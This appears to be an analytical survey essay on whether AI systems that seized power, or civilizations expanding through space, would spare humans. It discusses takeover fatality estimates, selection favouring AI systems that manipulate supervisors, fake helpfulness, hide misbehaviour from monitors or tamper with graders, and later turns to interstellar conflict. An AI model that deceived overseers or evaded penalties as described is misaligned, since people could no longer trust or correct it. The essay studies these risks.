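A little might be enough, because people need very few resources by the standards of the solar system. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes far more energy, since crops typically store only around 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, but the total is still tiny.

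Yudkowsky replies that an AI would have to want to spare the Earth, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its income. Leaving a gap in a shell around the Sun so that light could reach the Earth would reduce the AI's income by the same fraction as a gift of $77 would reduce the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give any particular stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. He could make only about 2.2 billion such gifts before running out of money, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

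This refutes the claim that people would be safe simply because space is large. But an AI might still be willing to give up the resources needed to spare people, as Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in his reply to Soares on *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an expanding AI by closer to a month than a year, and estimated that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting nature, honouring gods that others don't believe in, and many other things that bring them no material benefit.

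Christiano also thought an AI would be more likely to care about people than about most other things, because they would have created it and it would have dealt with them throughout its existence. Minds tend to have messy preferences, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would be completely indifferent to people. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, rather than 99%.

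Soares replied that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values in general. He also worried that slight concern might be of the wrong kind. A person who loves nature might still redesign an ecosystem to remove the suffering in it. An AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might similarly replace us with creatures that suited its preferences better.

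They agree that the sacrifice would be very small but disagree about what AI systems will want, so calculating its size can't settle the question. Human generosity is only partly relevant, because people evolved to live in groups, whereas developers shape AI systems by training them. The training uses a huge amount of human writing, including a lot about both kindness and cruelty.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

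In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he described as low-effort and very speculative, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend seized effectively all power. He guessed that about half of all people would die on average and that the chance of extinction was about 25%. Both figures assume that a takeover happens, so if the chance of a takeover were 10%, for example, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 2.5%.

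He estimates a 25% chance of extinction. About 15 percentage points of that come from industrial expansion that displaces people, about 5 from violence and other measures to take or keep power, and about 4 from AI systems whose goal is to kill people or change them beyond recognition. The displacement would follow a seizure of power that might itself be violent.

To estimate the risk from expansion, Greenblatt started with an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care about people themselves, or they might expect a reward from someone else who does, such as an alien civilization they meet later. He thought there was about a 15% chance that such a motive would not be enough. People would then escape this danger with a probability of

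0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

He raised this slightly because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, and arrived at about a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity.

The result depends heavily on the first guess. One commenter on the notes could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%. At 15%, the same calculation puts people's chance of escaping at only about 13%. We can't test which guess is better by experiment, so the estimate is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for predicting how many would die.

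An AI that cared slightly about people might also save them but little else. Redwood Research's notes describe an AI that boils the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually obtain. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only about a trillionth, so an AI with the weakest motives to save people might choose that instead. He doesn't count this as death if the people agree to it, but many others would count it as death.

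All these estimates assume that an AI would lose little by waiting. A month's delay is trivial for an AI with no rivals and billions of years ahead of it. An impatient AI might not accept even that, although Greenblatt notes that impatient systems would also have less reason to take over and more reason to make deals with people.

An AI system would lose more by waiting if it had rivals. Suppose two AI systems control industries of equal size, and one stops growing for a month to keep the Earth livable. If both industries double every year, the one that waited ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If they double every week, it ends up only about a twentieth as large, which could leave it unable to protect itself or anyone else. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than complete indifference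 to humans. The AI systems could avoid this race by all agreeing to spare the Earth, but each would have to trust the others to slow down.

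## Can tolerance last if selection favours growth?

An AI system that stops growing for a month to keep the Earth livable falls behind rivals that don't stop. The same can happen to any tolerant population that lives alongside a greedier one, because the resources it leaves to others don't help it reproduce.

Suppose that two kinds of AI instance start out equally common, and that tolerance makes one kind leave 1% fewer copies in each generation. After 100 generations, there are 37 tolerant instances for every 100 greedy ones. After 1,000 generations, there is one tolerant instance for about every 23,000 greedy ones. Selection, the process by which types that leave more copies become more common, is enough to cause this, even if nobody attacks the tolerant kind or persuades it to be less tolerant. An agreement to share could therefore fail even if everyone who made it kept it, because their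 descendants would be a tiny minority.

### The parable of the tribes

*The Parable of the Tribes* (Schmookler, 1984) makes an early version of this argument about human societies. It starts from the Malthusian premise that human numbers keep rising unless many people die early. A growing society that reaches its neighbour's border must then either accept those deaths or take its neighbour's land. Schmookler argues that, with no higher power to prevent it, some societies will take the land.

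He then imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if they all choose to, but one might prefer conquest. It might destroy one neighbour and absorb another. A third might flee to poorer land and leave its territory to the aggressor. A fourth might defend itself successfully, but only by copying whatever made the aggressor strong. In all four cases power spreads, and no tribe can prevent this by remaining peaceful.

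Schmookler thinks this process is slow, and that weak societies can survive beside strong ones for centuries. He also doesn't claim that people care mainly about power. He draws a comparison with British moths, which became darker over generations because birds ate the pale ones that stood out against the soot. Colour determined which moths survived but had little to do with how they flew or what they ate.

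The parable is a good argument against relying on everyone to be peaceful, but a weaker argument that conflict will wipe out humanity. Only one of the four tribes dies out, while the others are conquered, displaced or armed. Each tribe faces the aggressor alone, although several peaceful tribes could defend one another. The Malthusian premise also fits the modern world badly, since families in most countries have become smaller without food running out. Schmookler partly anticipates this last objection, because he thinks selection came to favour societies that wanted more power than their material needs required. He sees government as the only remedy, but adds that governments have often served the powerful.

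In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds that run as software. Minds that spent time on art, play or friendship would have less left for earning resources and making copies, so they might be replaced by minds that did nothing but compete, even if nobody would consider the resulting world worth having. Bostrom thought reliable protection against this would require a single authority at the top of the world order, which he called a singleton. It might be a democratic world government or an AI system, but it would have to be able to control which minds multiplied.

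### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition between companies and between armies to drive natural selection among AI systems. Selection can act on these systems because they vary, pass on features to their successors and differ in how widely they spread. He argues that it usually favours selfish behaviour.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies only tell theirs not to get caught. An agent that may break the law has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus a few more, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Even if some developers build AI systems that put people first, he expects less altruistic systems to outcompete them.

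"Selfish" here describes an effect rather than a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well, because this reduces human control. The system might only be doing what its users asked.

Selection could act quickly on AI systems. Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, but he is imagining systems that rewrite their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. If tolerant and greedy instances started in equal numbers and tolerance reduced growth by 1% per generation, there would still be 61 tolerant instances for every 100 greedy ones after 50 generations, but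 practically none after a million.

The argument also depends on who decides which AI systems multiply. People decide this now, and most customers don't want a system that deceives them. Selection can favour animals that people find useful or pleasant, which is why there are far more dogs than wolves. Hendrycks expects this protection to weaken. In a story he calls speculative and far from certain, companies stop checking AI agents that have performed well for months or years, and the most successful agents manipulate the people supervising them.

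Tolerance might also last because software can copy itself exactly. If every AI instance were tolerant and made exact copies, there would be no greedier variant for selection to favour. Lo and Zhao make a similar point about their model, in which selection can spread a type of behaviour but can't create it. However, a single developer who built a greedier system would introduce such a variant.

### What conflict selects for

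The society with the most people doesn't always win. Levine and Modica (2012), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, model societies that live on separate plots of land and can disrupt one another. Strength in their model comes from free resources, meaning output that nobody needs for subsistence and that hasn't already gone on incentives to work, payments to the poor or luxuries for an elite. In the simplest case, a society of *z* people has free resources of

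*F = Y(z) − Bz*

where *Y(z)* is its total output and *B* is what each person needs to live. In this example, *B* is 1 and output is 20 times the square root of the population, so each extra person adds less than the one before.

| Population | Output | Needed to live | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 25 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 225 | 75 |
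| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Selection through conflict can favour limits on reproduction. A society that keeps its population at 100 has the most to spend on soldiers, while one that grows to 400 has nothing to spare and would have trouble defending itself. An AI population might make the same mistake by filling every chip with instances that earned only enough to pay for their electricity.

But limiting one's own numbers is different from tolerating a neighbour. In the same model, even strong societies disappear in the long run if they don't try to expand. Levine and Modica explain that an expansionist society tries to recover land that invaders take, while an unambitious one loses its territory bit by bit. This suggests that a tolerant society might last if it fought hard for its own land, without wanting anyone else's. The model also measures strength by a single number, and its long run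 might take longer to arrive than any real society lasts.

### Enforced limits

Restraint can last if greed is unprofitable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined rule-breakers kept half of the money, which gave him a good reason to enforce the rule.

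Ostrom studied communities where sharing had failed as well as ones where it had lasted. She found that lasting arrangements of this kind tend to have clear boundaries, members who watch one another, and penalties that start small and increase. Her successful cases show that people can enforce restraint without a singleton, but only when they can see who is cheating and the cheats are weaker than everyone else combined.

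Animals can respect limits without any officials. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied a strategy that he called "bourgeois", in which an animal fights to defend its own territory but retreats from anyone else's. Let *V* be the value of a territory and *C* the harm from losing a fight. Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its encounters. In a population where everyone follows the bourgeois strategy, each animal gains *V*/2 per encounter on average. An animal that always fights gains

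*V/2 + (V − C)/4*

because it keeps its own territory without a fight, but has an even chance of winning or losing whenever it intrudes. Fighting is worse if *C* is greater than *V*. If a territory is worth 10 and losing a fight costs 30, an animal that respects ownership gains 5 on average and an aggressive one gains nothing.

The strategy depends on fighting being dangerous for both sides, so it gives little protection against an intruder that is much stronger or attacks in a group, as chimpanzees do. Population growth creates another difficulty. In 1987 the biologist Alan Grafen pointed out that an animal that can't breed without a territory has almost nothing to lose by fighting for one. If a population keeps growing after all the land has owners, more and more animals will be in this position.

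In 2021 Bostrom and Carl Shulman considered how people might share the world with digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people with interests of their own. They pointed out that rapid copying would cause trouble for institutions that treat everyone equally. If each copy had a vote, for example, one mind that doubled its copies every day could outvote 300 million people after 29 days. Such institutions could include digital minds only if somebody limited copying or stopped each new copy from adding a vote.

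Such a limit needs constant enforcement, because any surviving illegal copies could keep multiplying. Controlling the chips that copies run on would probably be easier than searching for files. The limit would also have to apply almost everywhere. If one country allowed unlimited copying, selection would favour the systems running there, and other governments might abandon their own limits to keep up.

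### Tolerance that costs little growth

Selection against tolerance is weak if tolerance hardly slows growth. In 2012 Shulman argued that a civilization that wanted to fill space with happy lives could spread almost as fast as one that only wanted to spread, because it could postpone nearly everything it valued until there was nothing left to claim. Paul Christiano has made a similar argument about patient agents. Since more resources help with almost any long-term goal, agents with very different values may behave similarly while competing for them, and selection can't remove a value that doesn't yet affect behaviour.

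This reply assumes that the agents still have the same values when the race ends, perhaps after a very long time and many rounds of copying. It also assumes that they can wait until then to act on those values. A civilization can create happy lives later, but it can't bring back people who died during its expansion. To tolerate living humans, it therefore has to give up some growth while the race is still going on.

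Tolerance might still be only a small disadvantage, because exponential growth can't last long. Energy use could double only about 44 times from today's level before reaching the Sun's full output. If tolerance reduced a population's growth rate by 1% during that period, the population would end up about 26% smaller than a rival that had started at the same size. A 10% reduction would leave it about a twentieth as large as its rival. A one-time sacrifice matters even less, because a population that gave up a billionth of its resources and then grew as fast as its rival would stay just a billionth smaller.

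If each side's chance of winning a war equalled its share of their combined strength, a population 26% smaller than its rival would still have a 42% chance. However, selection doesn't stop when the population stops growing, because greedy instances can keep replacing tolerant ones. The example with 1,000 generations would then apply.

### Helping humans as insurance

Selection can also favour AI systems that help people. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping humans uses a share, *c*, of the resources that an AI instance could otherwise spend on copying itself. Each generation also has a probability, *p*, of a failure that hits a whole lineage at once, after which humans try to restore the instances that have helped them.

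Selection can favour helpful AI systems only if humans single them out, because every system can share the benefits of help. If one lineage improves public health, people become better able to support all AI systems, including those that contributed nothing. If humans then restore every instance equally, the helpful lineage has done all the work without gaining an advantage over its competitors.

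In the simplest case, humans always recognize helpers but give them no other rewards, and AI lineages can't repair themselves. Let *f* be the share of a lineage's instances that help. In a normal generation, the lineage grows in proportion to 1 − *cf*. After a shared failure, its size is proportional to *f*. Growth compounds, so selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. Apart from constants, this is

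*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *f = p/c*, or *f* = 1 if *p* exceeds *c*. If a failure has a 2% chance of happening in each generation and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, the favoured share is 0.2. The table compares lineages under these conditions, assuming that each instance humans restore leaves one copy.

| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal generation, relative to no help | Share restored after a failure | Typical size after 50 generations, relative to the best lineage |
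|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | Gone after the first failure |
| 0.1 | 99% | 10% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 8% |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which has a 64% chance of happening within 50 generations. The lineage that always helps recovers completely from every failure but grows too slowly in between.

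This incentive to help is fragile. With the same numbers, it disappears if humans identify helpers correctly less than about 86% of the time, or if AI lineages can do about 20% as much repair as humans can. The calculation assumes that instances choose independently. If all instances of a lineage acted alike, as copies of one model may well do, the ability to do 0.6% as much repair as humans would be enough to end all help.

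Rewarding helpers in normal times works better. If humans always recognized helpers and gave each one extra resources worth 10% of an instance's normal output, this would offset what helpers lose by helping, and selection would favour full help however rare failures were. But judging AI systems and rewarding the right ones takes effort. Lo and Zhao find that if everyone benefits equally from the result, selection among humans favours people who leave this work to others.

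### Penalties that favour faking

Humans can also punish AI systems that don't help. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping uses 10% of an instance's output, pretending to help uses 15%, and escaping to computers outside human control uses 20%. They assume that there are no shared failures and that humans misjudge one in ten of the instances that neither pretend nor escape.

Honest help then wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of the copies an offender would have made. If the penalty is smaller, an instance does better by ignoring humans and accepting the punishment. If it is larger, an instance does better by pretending to help, because humans wrongly punish a tenth of the honest helpers but never catch a good fake. If humans misjudged only one instance in 20, honest help would win even under the maximum penalty.

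Faking is a realistic concern. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which many of about 1,200 agents tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

Penalties also have to continue. Suppose helping uses 5% of resources, there are 50 AI generations in a human generation, and humans stop treating helpers differently. Within one human generation, the ratio of always-helpful instances to never-helpful ones would fall to about 8% of its starting level.

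### How much help people need

Selection might favour some help, but too little for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down. If the influence of AI grows without limit as AI instances outnumber people, the share of help that people need is

*f*_req = *β*₋/(*β*₊ + *β*₋)

where *β*₊ is the benefit from a unit of helpful activity and *β*₋ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, at least half of all AI activity has to help people. A share of 0.2 would be enough only if the benefit were more than four times the harm. The requirement is lower if the influence of AI levels off, because people's own population growth can then make up for some of the harm.

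If AI lineages can recover from failures and outgrow people without human help, a lasting shortfall in human support per AI instance drives the human population to zero. AI growth alone can cause this shortfall, because a fixed amount of support is divided among more and more instances.

Suppose humans always recognize helpers, *p* and *c* are still 0.02 and 0.10, and each instance can at first do 1% as much repair as humans would do for it. The favoured share of help is then about 0.19. If the AI population grows tenfold, the human support available to each instance falls to a tenth, and the favoured share falls to about 0.10. The share reaches zero when the population is about 20 times its original size. A population that doubled every year would reach that size in a little over four years, even if no instance became better at repairing itself.

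The incentive to help would disappear in four years, but people could still see a lot of helpful behaviour long afterwards. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after human control ends, the AI population typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is about 12 to 45 human generations. The dilution also applies only to support that gets used up, such as replacement chips or engineers' time, and not to a software patch, which can repair any number of copies.

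AI lineages that can't repair themselves at all are much less dangerous, because they depend on people to restore them and lose that help if they do too much harm. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the AI population collapses after people decline, then grows again once people are numerous. Lo and Zhao prove that AI that can't repair itself can't drive human numbers towards zero, provided its influence on people has an upper limit. But a population in the model can recover after falling to a tiny fraction of its size, whereas a real one might die out.

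Selection can also end this dependence. If targeting is perfect and each restored instance leaves one copy, an instance that gives up 10% of its output to help people gets back ten units of restoration for each unit it gives up. If lineages can use some of their output to repair themselves, selection favours helping people until self-repair gives a better return, and then favours giving no help.

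Luck sometimes decides the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which AI lineages could repair themselves and human support depended on the number of people. In 52% of them, selection came to favour enough help within ten human generations. Frequent early failures could save people by holding back the AI population while people became numerous enough to provide valuable support.

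Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values in which AI lineages couldn't repair themselves. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them, and in 36% when humans also gave rewards worth 20% of normal output. They caution that these percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows the real values.

The model assumes that self-directed AI would harm people, so it can't be used to test whether that is true. It also gives neither population a carrying capacity. When people and AI coexist in its main result, both grow forever, which can't happen on a finite planet. The model is therefore more useful for studying whether selection favours help while there is still room than for studying what happens when both populations need the same land. Helping people when land is scarce might mean giving up land as well as income. If that raised *c* from 0.10 to 0.20, the favoured share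 in the simplest case would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

### Coexistence under governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents a model in which growth does have limits. People supply AI systems with energy, data, maintenance and legal permission, and AI systems supply prediction, coordination and physical help. Institutions monitor the AI systems and can reverse their actions. Chakraborty proves that, under certain conditions, this arrangement settles into the same stable state wherever it starts.

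The assumptions do most of the work. With a single variable, *x*, the equation would be

*dx/dt = b − ax − νx*³

Here *b* is support from outside, *a* is the strength of self-limits, governance and penalties for conflict minus the strength of mutual benefit, and *ν* is a brake that becomes much stronger as *x* grows. If *a* is positive, *x* settles at the same value wherever it starts. The full model has many variables, but stability similarly requires the restraining forces to outweigh mutual benefit, which can otherwise reinforce itself. Runaway growth is impossible because the equations contain a brake.

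The model also defines coexistence as any state in which nothing changes any more, even if people are doing badly or no one is alive. If there were no outside support and the condition for stability held, every variable, including human viability, would settle at zero, and this would still count as a coexistence equilibrium.

The simulations are less reassuring than the proof. Chakraborty tried 1,225 starting points in a simplified version of the model with governance. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit for anyone. AI tended to dominate when it was already highly developed at the start. If the condition for stability held, every starting point would lead to the same outcome, so the proof doesn't cover these simulations.

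In the simulations, removing governance lowered an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320. Governance so strict that it held back useful AI development lowered the index to 0.352. Chakraborty presents these results as tests of the model, not as measurements of real societies.

Even a perfect score on this index wouldn't show that tolerance can survive selection, because the model has no AI types competing to leave more copies. All its agents move towards higher values of one shared measure of coexistence, so none of them resembles the ambitious tribe in Schmookler's parable. A better test would start with people and tolerant AI systems sharing a full world, then add a few greedy AI systems. Tolerance would last only if the newcomers lost more through enforcement, or through losing human help, than they gained by taking people's share.

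## Does room in space prevent conflict or spread it?

Two populations that live far enough apart may not share a limit. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, and even the nearest one to the Sun is over four light years away, so space seems to offer growing populations a way to avoid each other. In the best-known story about civilizations among the stars, however, distance does not prevent conflict.

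### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), a scientist takes as axioms that civilizations put survival first and that they keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays fixed. The scientist adds the "chain of suspicion," in which neither of two civilizations can tell whether the other is peaceful or trusts it, and the "technological explosion," a sudden advance that could make a weak civilization dangerous within a few centuries. Another character concludes that any civilization that reveals itself can expect others to destroy it.

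Population growth alone gives civilizations a reason to expect a conflict of interest one day, but not to attack today. If they could trust each other's promises, they could agree on a border and avoid the losses from war. If technology advanced slowly, a strong civilization could leave a weak neighbour alone until the neighbour became a threat. Waiting seems dangerous only because civilizations suspect each other and technology can advance suddenly.

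Both premises are plausible, but sudden advances also make an attack less reliable. An attacker 50 light years away sees its target as it was 50 years ago, and a weapon travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs another 500 years to arrive. The target therefore has 550 years to advance beyond what the attacker saw. Humans went from the first radio experiments to the Moon in about 80 years.

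Putting survival first doesn't always favour attacking either. Suppose a neighbour would destroy us with probability *q* if we left it alone. Our weapon works with probability *s*, and a neighbour that survives it destroys us with probability *u*. The attack might also reveal us to a third civilization, which destroys us with probability *e*. Attacking makes us safer only if, roughly,

*q* > (1 − *s*)*u* + *e*

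If *q* is 5%, *u* is 50% and *e* is 2%, a weapon that works 90% of the time raises our risk from 5% to about 7%, while one that works 99% of the time lowers it to about 2.5%. In 2013 Janne Korhonen drew on the history of nuclear deterrence to argue that rational civilizations should avoid unprovoked attacks, because they could rarely be sure of success.

The axiom about expansion is also hard to reconcile with hiding. An expanding civilization uses more and more energy and must shed the waste heat, which distant telescopes could detect as infrared light. Radio silence wouldn't have hidden the Earth either, because living things have kept oxygen in its atmosphere for more than two billion years. A nearby civilization that wanted to prevent all future rivals could have sterilized the planet long before humans built radios.

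Civilizations may also expand for reasons other than population growth. Scientific American's *Galactic Extremism* suggests that only an existential threat or an extreme belief might drive a species across interstellar space. If so, the civilizations most likely to reach us would not be typical in how they behave.

### Settlers who become strangers

The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, made a related argument in a 2018 journal paper and a shorter article for Nautilus. Torres argued that even if we never meet aliens, our descendants could become alien to each other. Natural selection would adapt settlers to different planets, and they would use technology to change their own bodies and brains much faster. Their languages and ideologies would diverge too. Some species might doubt that others were conscious, and so see nothing wrong with killing them.

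Torres expects these differences to destroy trust. Each species would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would see this as preparation for an attack and arm themselves in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

On Earth, a state can break the cycle by protecting people from each other, but only if it responds in time. A call for help from the star Gliese 581, about 20 light years away, would take 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 to get there. Torres also doubts that the threat of retaliation would keep the peace, because there could be billions of species and a victim might not know which one had attacked. A species that feared its neighbour might therefore start a preventive war.

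The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres, worries about wars nearer the Earth. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* quotes the central claim of his book *Dark Skies* (2020): "Space colonization is likely to result in human extinction and should be avoided." He fears that colonies would fight each other or the Earth, that someone would steer an asteroid into the Earth, and that settlers might evolve into beings who cared little about us. But he supports asteroid defence, science, and satellites for checking whether countries keep to treaties, according to Crawford (2022) in *Brightening the Skies*.

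The space-settlement advocate Al Globus replies in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that asteroids make poor weapons. Hitting the Earth with one requires precise control, often years in advance, while other people are tracking it, and a delay of a few minutes is enough to make it miss. Nuclear weapons are smaller and much easier to hide. This is a good argument about a government that wants to win a war, but it is less reassuring about a group that wants to kill everyone, because a large asteroid could do that more reliably than a nuclear war.

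Globus also complains that Deudney never compares the risks of settling space with those of staying on Earth. If many settlements could survive on their own, losing the Earth wouldn't end humanity. Suppose each settled world has a 10% chance of dying out in a century. If people live on five worlds with independent risks, the chance that all five die out is one in 100,000. If settling space also creates a 1% chance of a war that destroys all five, the risk of extinction is about a thousand times higher, but still much lower than the 10% for people with only one world. Deudney's conclusion therefore holds only if settlement adds a large risk that all the worlds share.

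Distance isn't much of an obstacle to government within the solar system. A message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. Crawford points out that a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, when Americans drafted their federal constitution. He thinks space settlements could belong to a similar federation from the start. He agrees with Deudney that expansion without common institutions would be dangerous, and acknowledges that federation didn't prevent the American Civil War. A federation could do far less for planets 20 light years apart, but attacking them would also be harder.

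### Is a war between stars worth fighting?

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), thinks isolation would make war less likely, because people fight over scarce resources with rivals who could take them. "Why should I care about what my neighbours 200 light years away are doing?" he asks. He also thinks Torres's argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, which is much weaker than showing that one would happen.

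The settlement of the Pacific supports part of this reply. Finney describes how the population of Hawaii grew from perhaps a single canoe of settlers to more than 300,000 people, after which, according to some archaeologists, wars became more common. Hawaiians fought other chiefdoms and islands within Hawaii. The distance to Tahiti, more than 4,000 kilometres, protected them from war with Tahitians, but the new land they had settled eventually faced shortages too.

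The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that defenders would have much better information and supplies than attackers who had crossed interstellar space. If the defenders were about to lose, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. In his view, anyone who wanted resources would do better to settle one of the billions of undefended stars.

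This is a strong argument against plunder, but the attackers Torres describes want to remove a threat, so they lose nothing if the defenders wreck their own planet. Biological weapons might also appeal to them. *Dark Skies* (2023), a review of Deudney's book, suggests that new human species could make new kinds of biological warfare possible, presumably because a disease might spare the attackers. Ćirković points out that few natural diseases harm only one species, though attackers might engineer one that does.

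Two older estimates of the resources needed for interstellar war seem to conflict. In 1980 Freitas, who later studied self-copying nanomachines, argued that the energy required would be trivial for a civilization that controlled a star's entire output. In 1986 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that interstellar war would require far more time and resources than wars on a single planet. He thought a typical civilization might fight a major war only once in 50,000 years.

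Both could be right, because the burden of sending a fleet depends on the size of the civilization. A million-tonne fleet moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10^23 joules. Humanity would need about 700 years to use that much energy at today's rate, but the Sun gives it off in about a thousandth of a second. If the fleet crashed into a planet without slowing down, it would release roughly as much energy as the asteroid that helped to wipe out the dinosaurs. Distance therefore protects well against small populations, but much less against one that has grown enough to use most of a star's energy.

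Wars as rare as Hart expected could still be dangerous over long periods. One war every 50,000 years adds up to 20 in a million years. If each had a 1% chance of destroying a civilization, the civilization would have an 82% chance of surviving for a million years but only a 13% chance of surviving for ten million.

Destroying a whole galaxy with one weapon is much less plausible. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars away from each other would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy, and would take at least tens of millions of years. A disaster that spread by itself wouldn't need this much energy to start. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) discusses self-copying machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light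 and destroy everything in its path. If a million independent civilizations each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one within a century would be 63%.

A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light might escape a disaster such as vacuum decay. The expansion of the universe could make this possible, because very distant regions will become permanently unable to affect each other. Without expansion, light would eventually catch anything slower. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay.

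### The fastest settlers

Even if settlers never fight, selection affects who reaches new stars first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models a wave of settlements that grow for a while and then launch ships to other stars. He assumes that settlers have varied aims and act independently, and that whoever lands on an empty world first keeps it.

For example, suppose each journey covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, and there are two kinds of settler. Impatient settlers launch their ships after 100 years, when they can build just enough for one to survive. Patient settlers wait 500 years and found 1,000 new settlements each time. After 10,000 years, the impatient settlers have travelled about 830 light years and the patient ones about 190, so everyone at the frontier is impatient even though patient settlers are far more numerous overall.

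This competition for speed pushes settlers at the front to the limit of what they can survive. If a settlement there could found more than one new settlement on average, some of its descendants could launch sooner, accept heavier losses and pull ahead. So each settlement at the very front founds only one more on average, however many ships it launches, and the population there doesn't grow.

Settlers would also work hard to make ships tougher. If ships face a constant risk of destruction per light year, and only one in a trillion survives the journey, halving that risk raises the survival rate to one in a million. Halving it again raises the rate to one in a thousand.

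Settlers like these would have little reason to attack Earth, because anyone who stopped to fight would fall behind. Hanson's model predicts quiet regions behind the frontier, with vast unused resources and a few stragglers in a hurry to leave. People could live safely in such a region only if nobody arrived later to use what the pioneers had left. On a mailing list in 1998, a critic predicted that mutations would turn some of the pioneers' descendants into "squatters" who would use those leftover resources. Hanson replied that this sounded plausible but that he hadn't modelled it.

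Selection may also be weaker than he assumed. *Space races* describes settlement by long-distance jumps, which involve few generations and so give selection less time to act. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. They may be able to enforce restraint if they agree on it before they spread, but selection against restraint will be much harder to stop once they are light years apart.

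### Where expanding civilizations meet

In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues published a model of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent other advanced civilizations from arising there. They meant the model to explain why humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe. If expanding civilizations were going to fill most of the available space, few new ones would arise later.

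The researchers estimated that such civilizations already occupy 40% to 50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We might not see them because light from a fast-expanding civilization arrives only shortly before the civilization does. If one starts at a distance *D* and expands at a speed *v*, the warning time is

*D*(1/*v* − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the speed of light. For a civilization that starts a billion light years away, this is a billion years at half the speed of light but only about 110 million years at 90%. (This ignores the expansion of the universe.)

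When two of these civilizations meet in the model, neither expands across the border. The model leaves open whether they fight, trade or ignore each other. War between them might be less likely than their history of growth suggests. Both outgrew the "light cage" long ago, so neither is still growing exponentially. If both have also reached the limits of technology, the balance of power may hardly change, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a lasting bargain.

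A young civilization in the path of an old one can't rely on such a balance. Grabby civilizations stop new ones from arising, but the model doesn't specify what happens to people who already live on a planet they reach.

### The silent sky

Astronomers have found no confirmed artificial signals from other stars and no alien probes. Hanson cites a 1997 study which concluded that no civilization around the nearby stars it covered was intercepting even 1% of its star's light. The Fermi paradox is the contrast between this lack of evidence and the number of places where life might have started.

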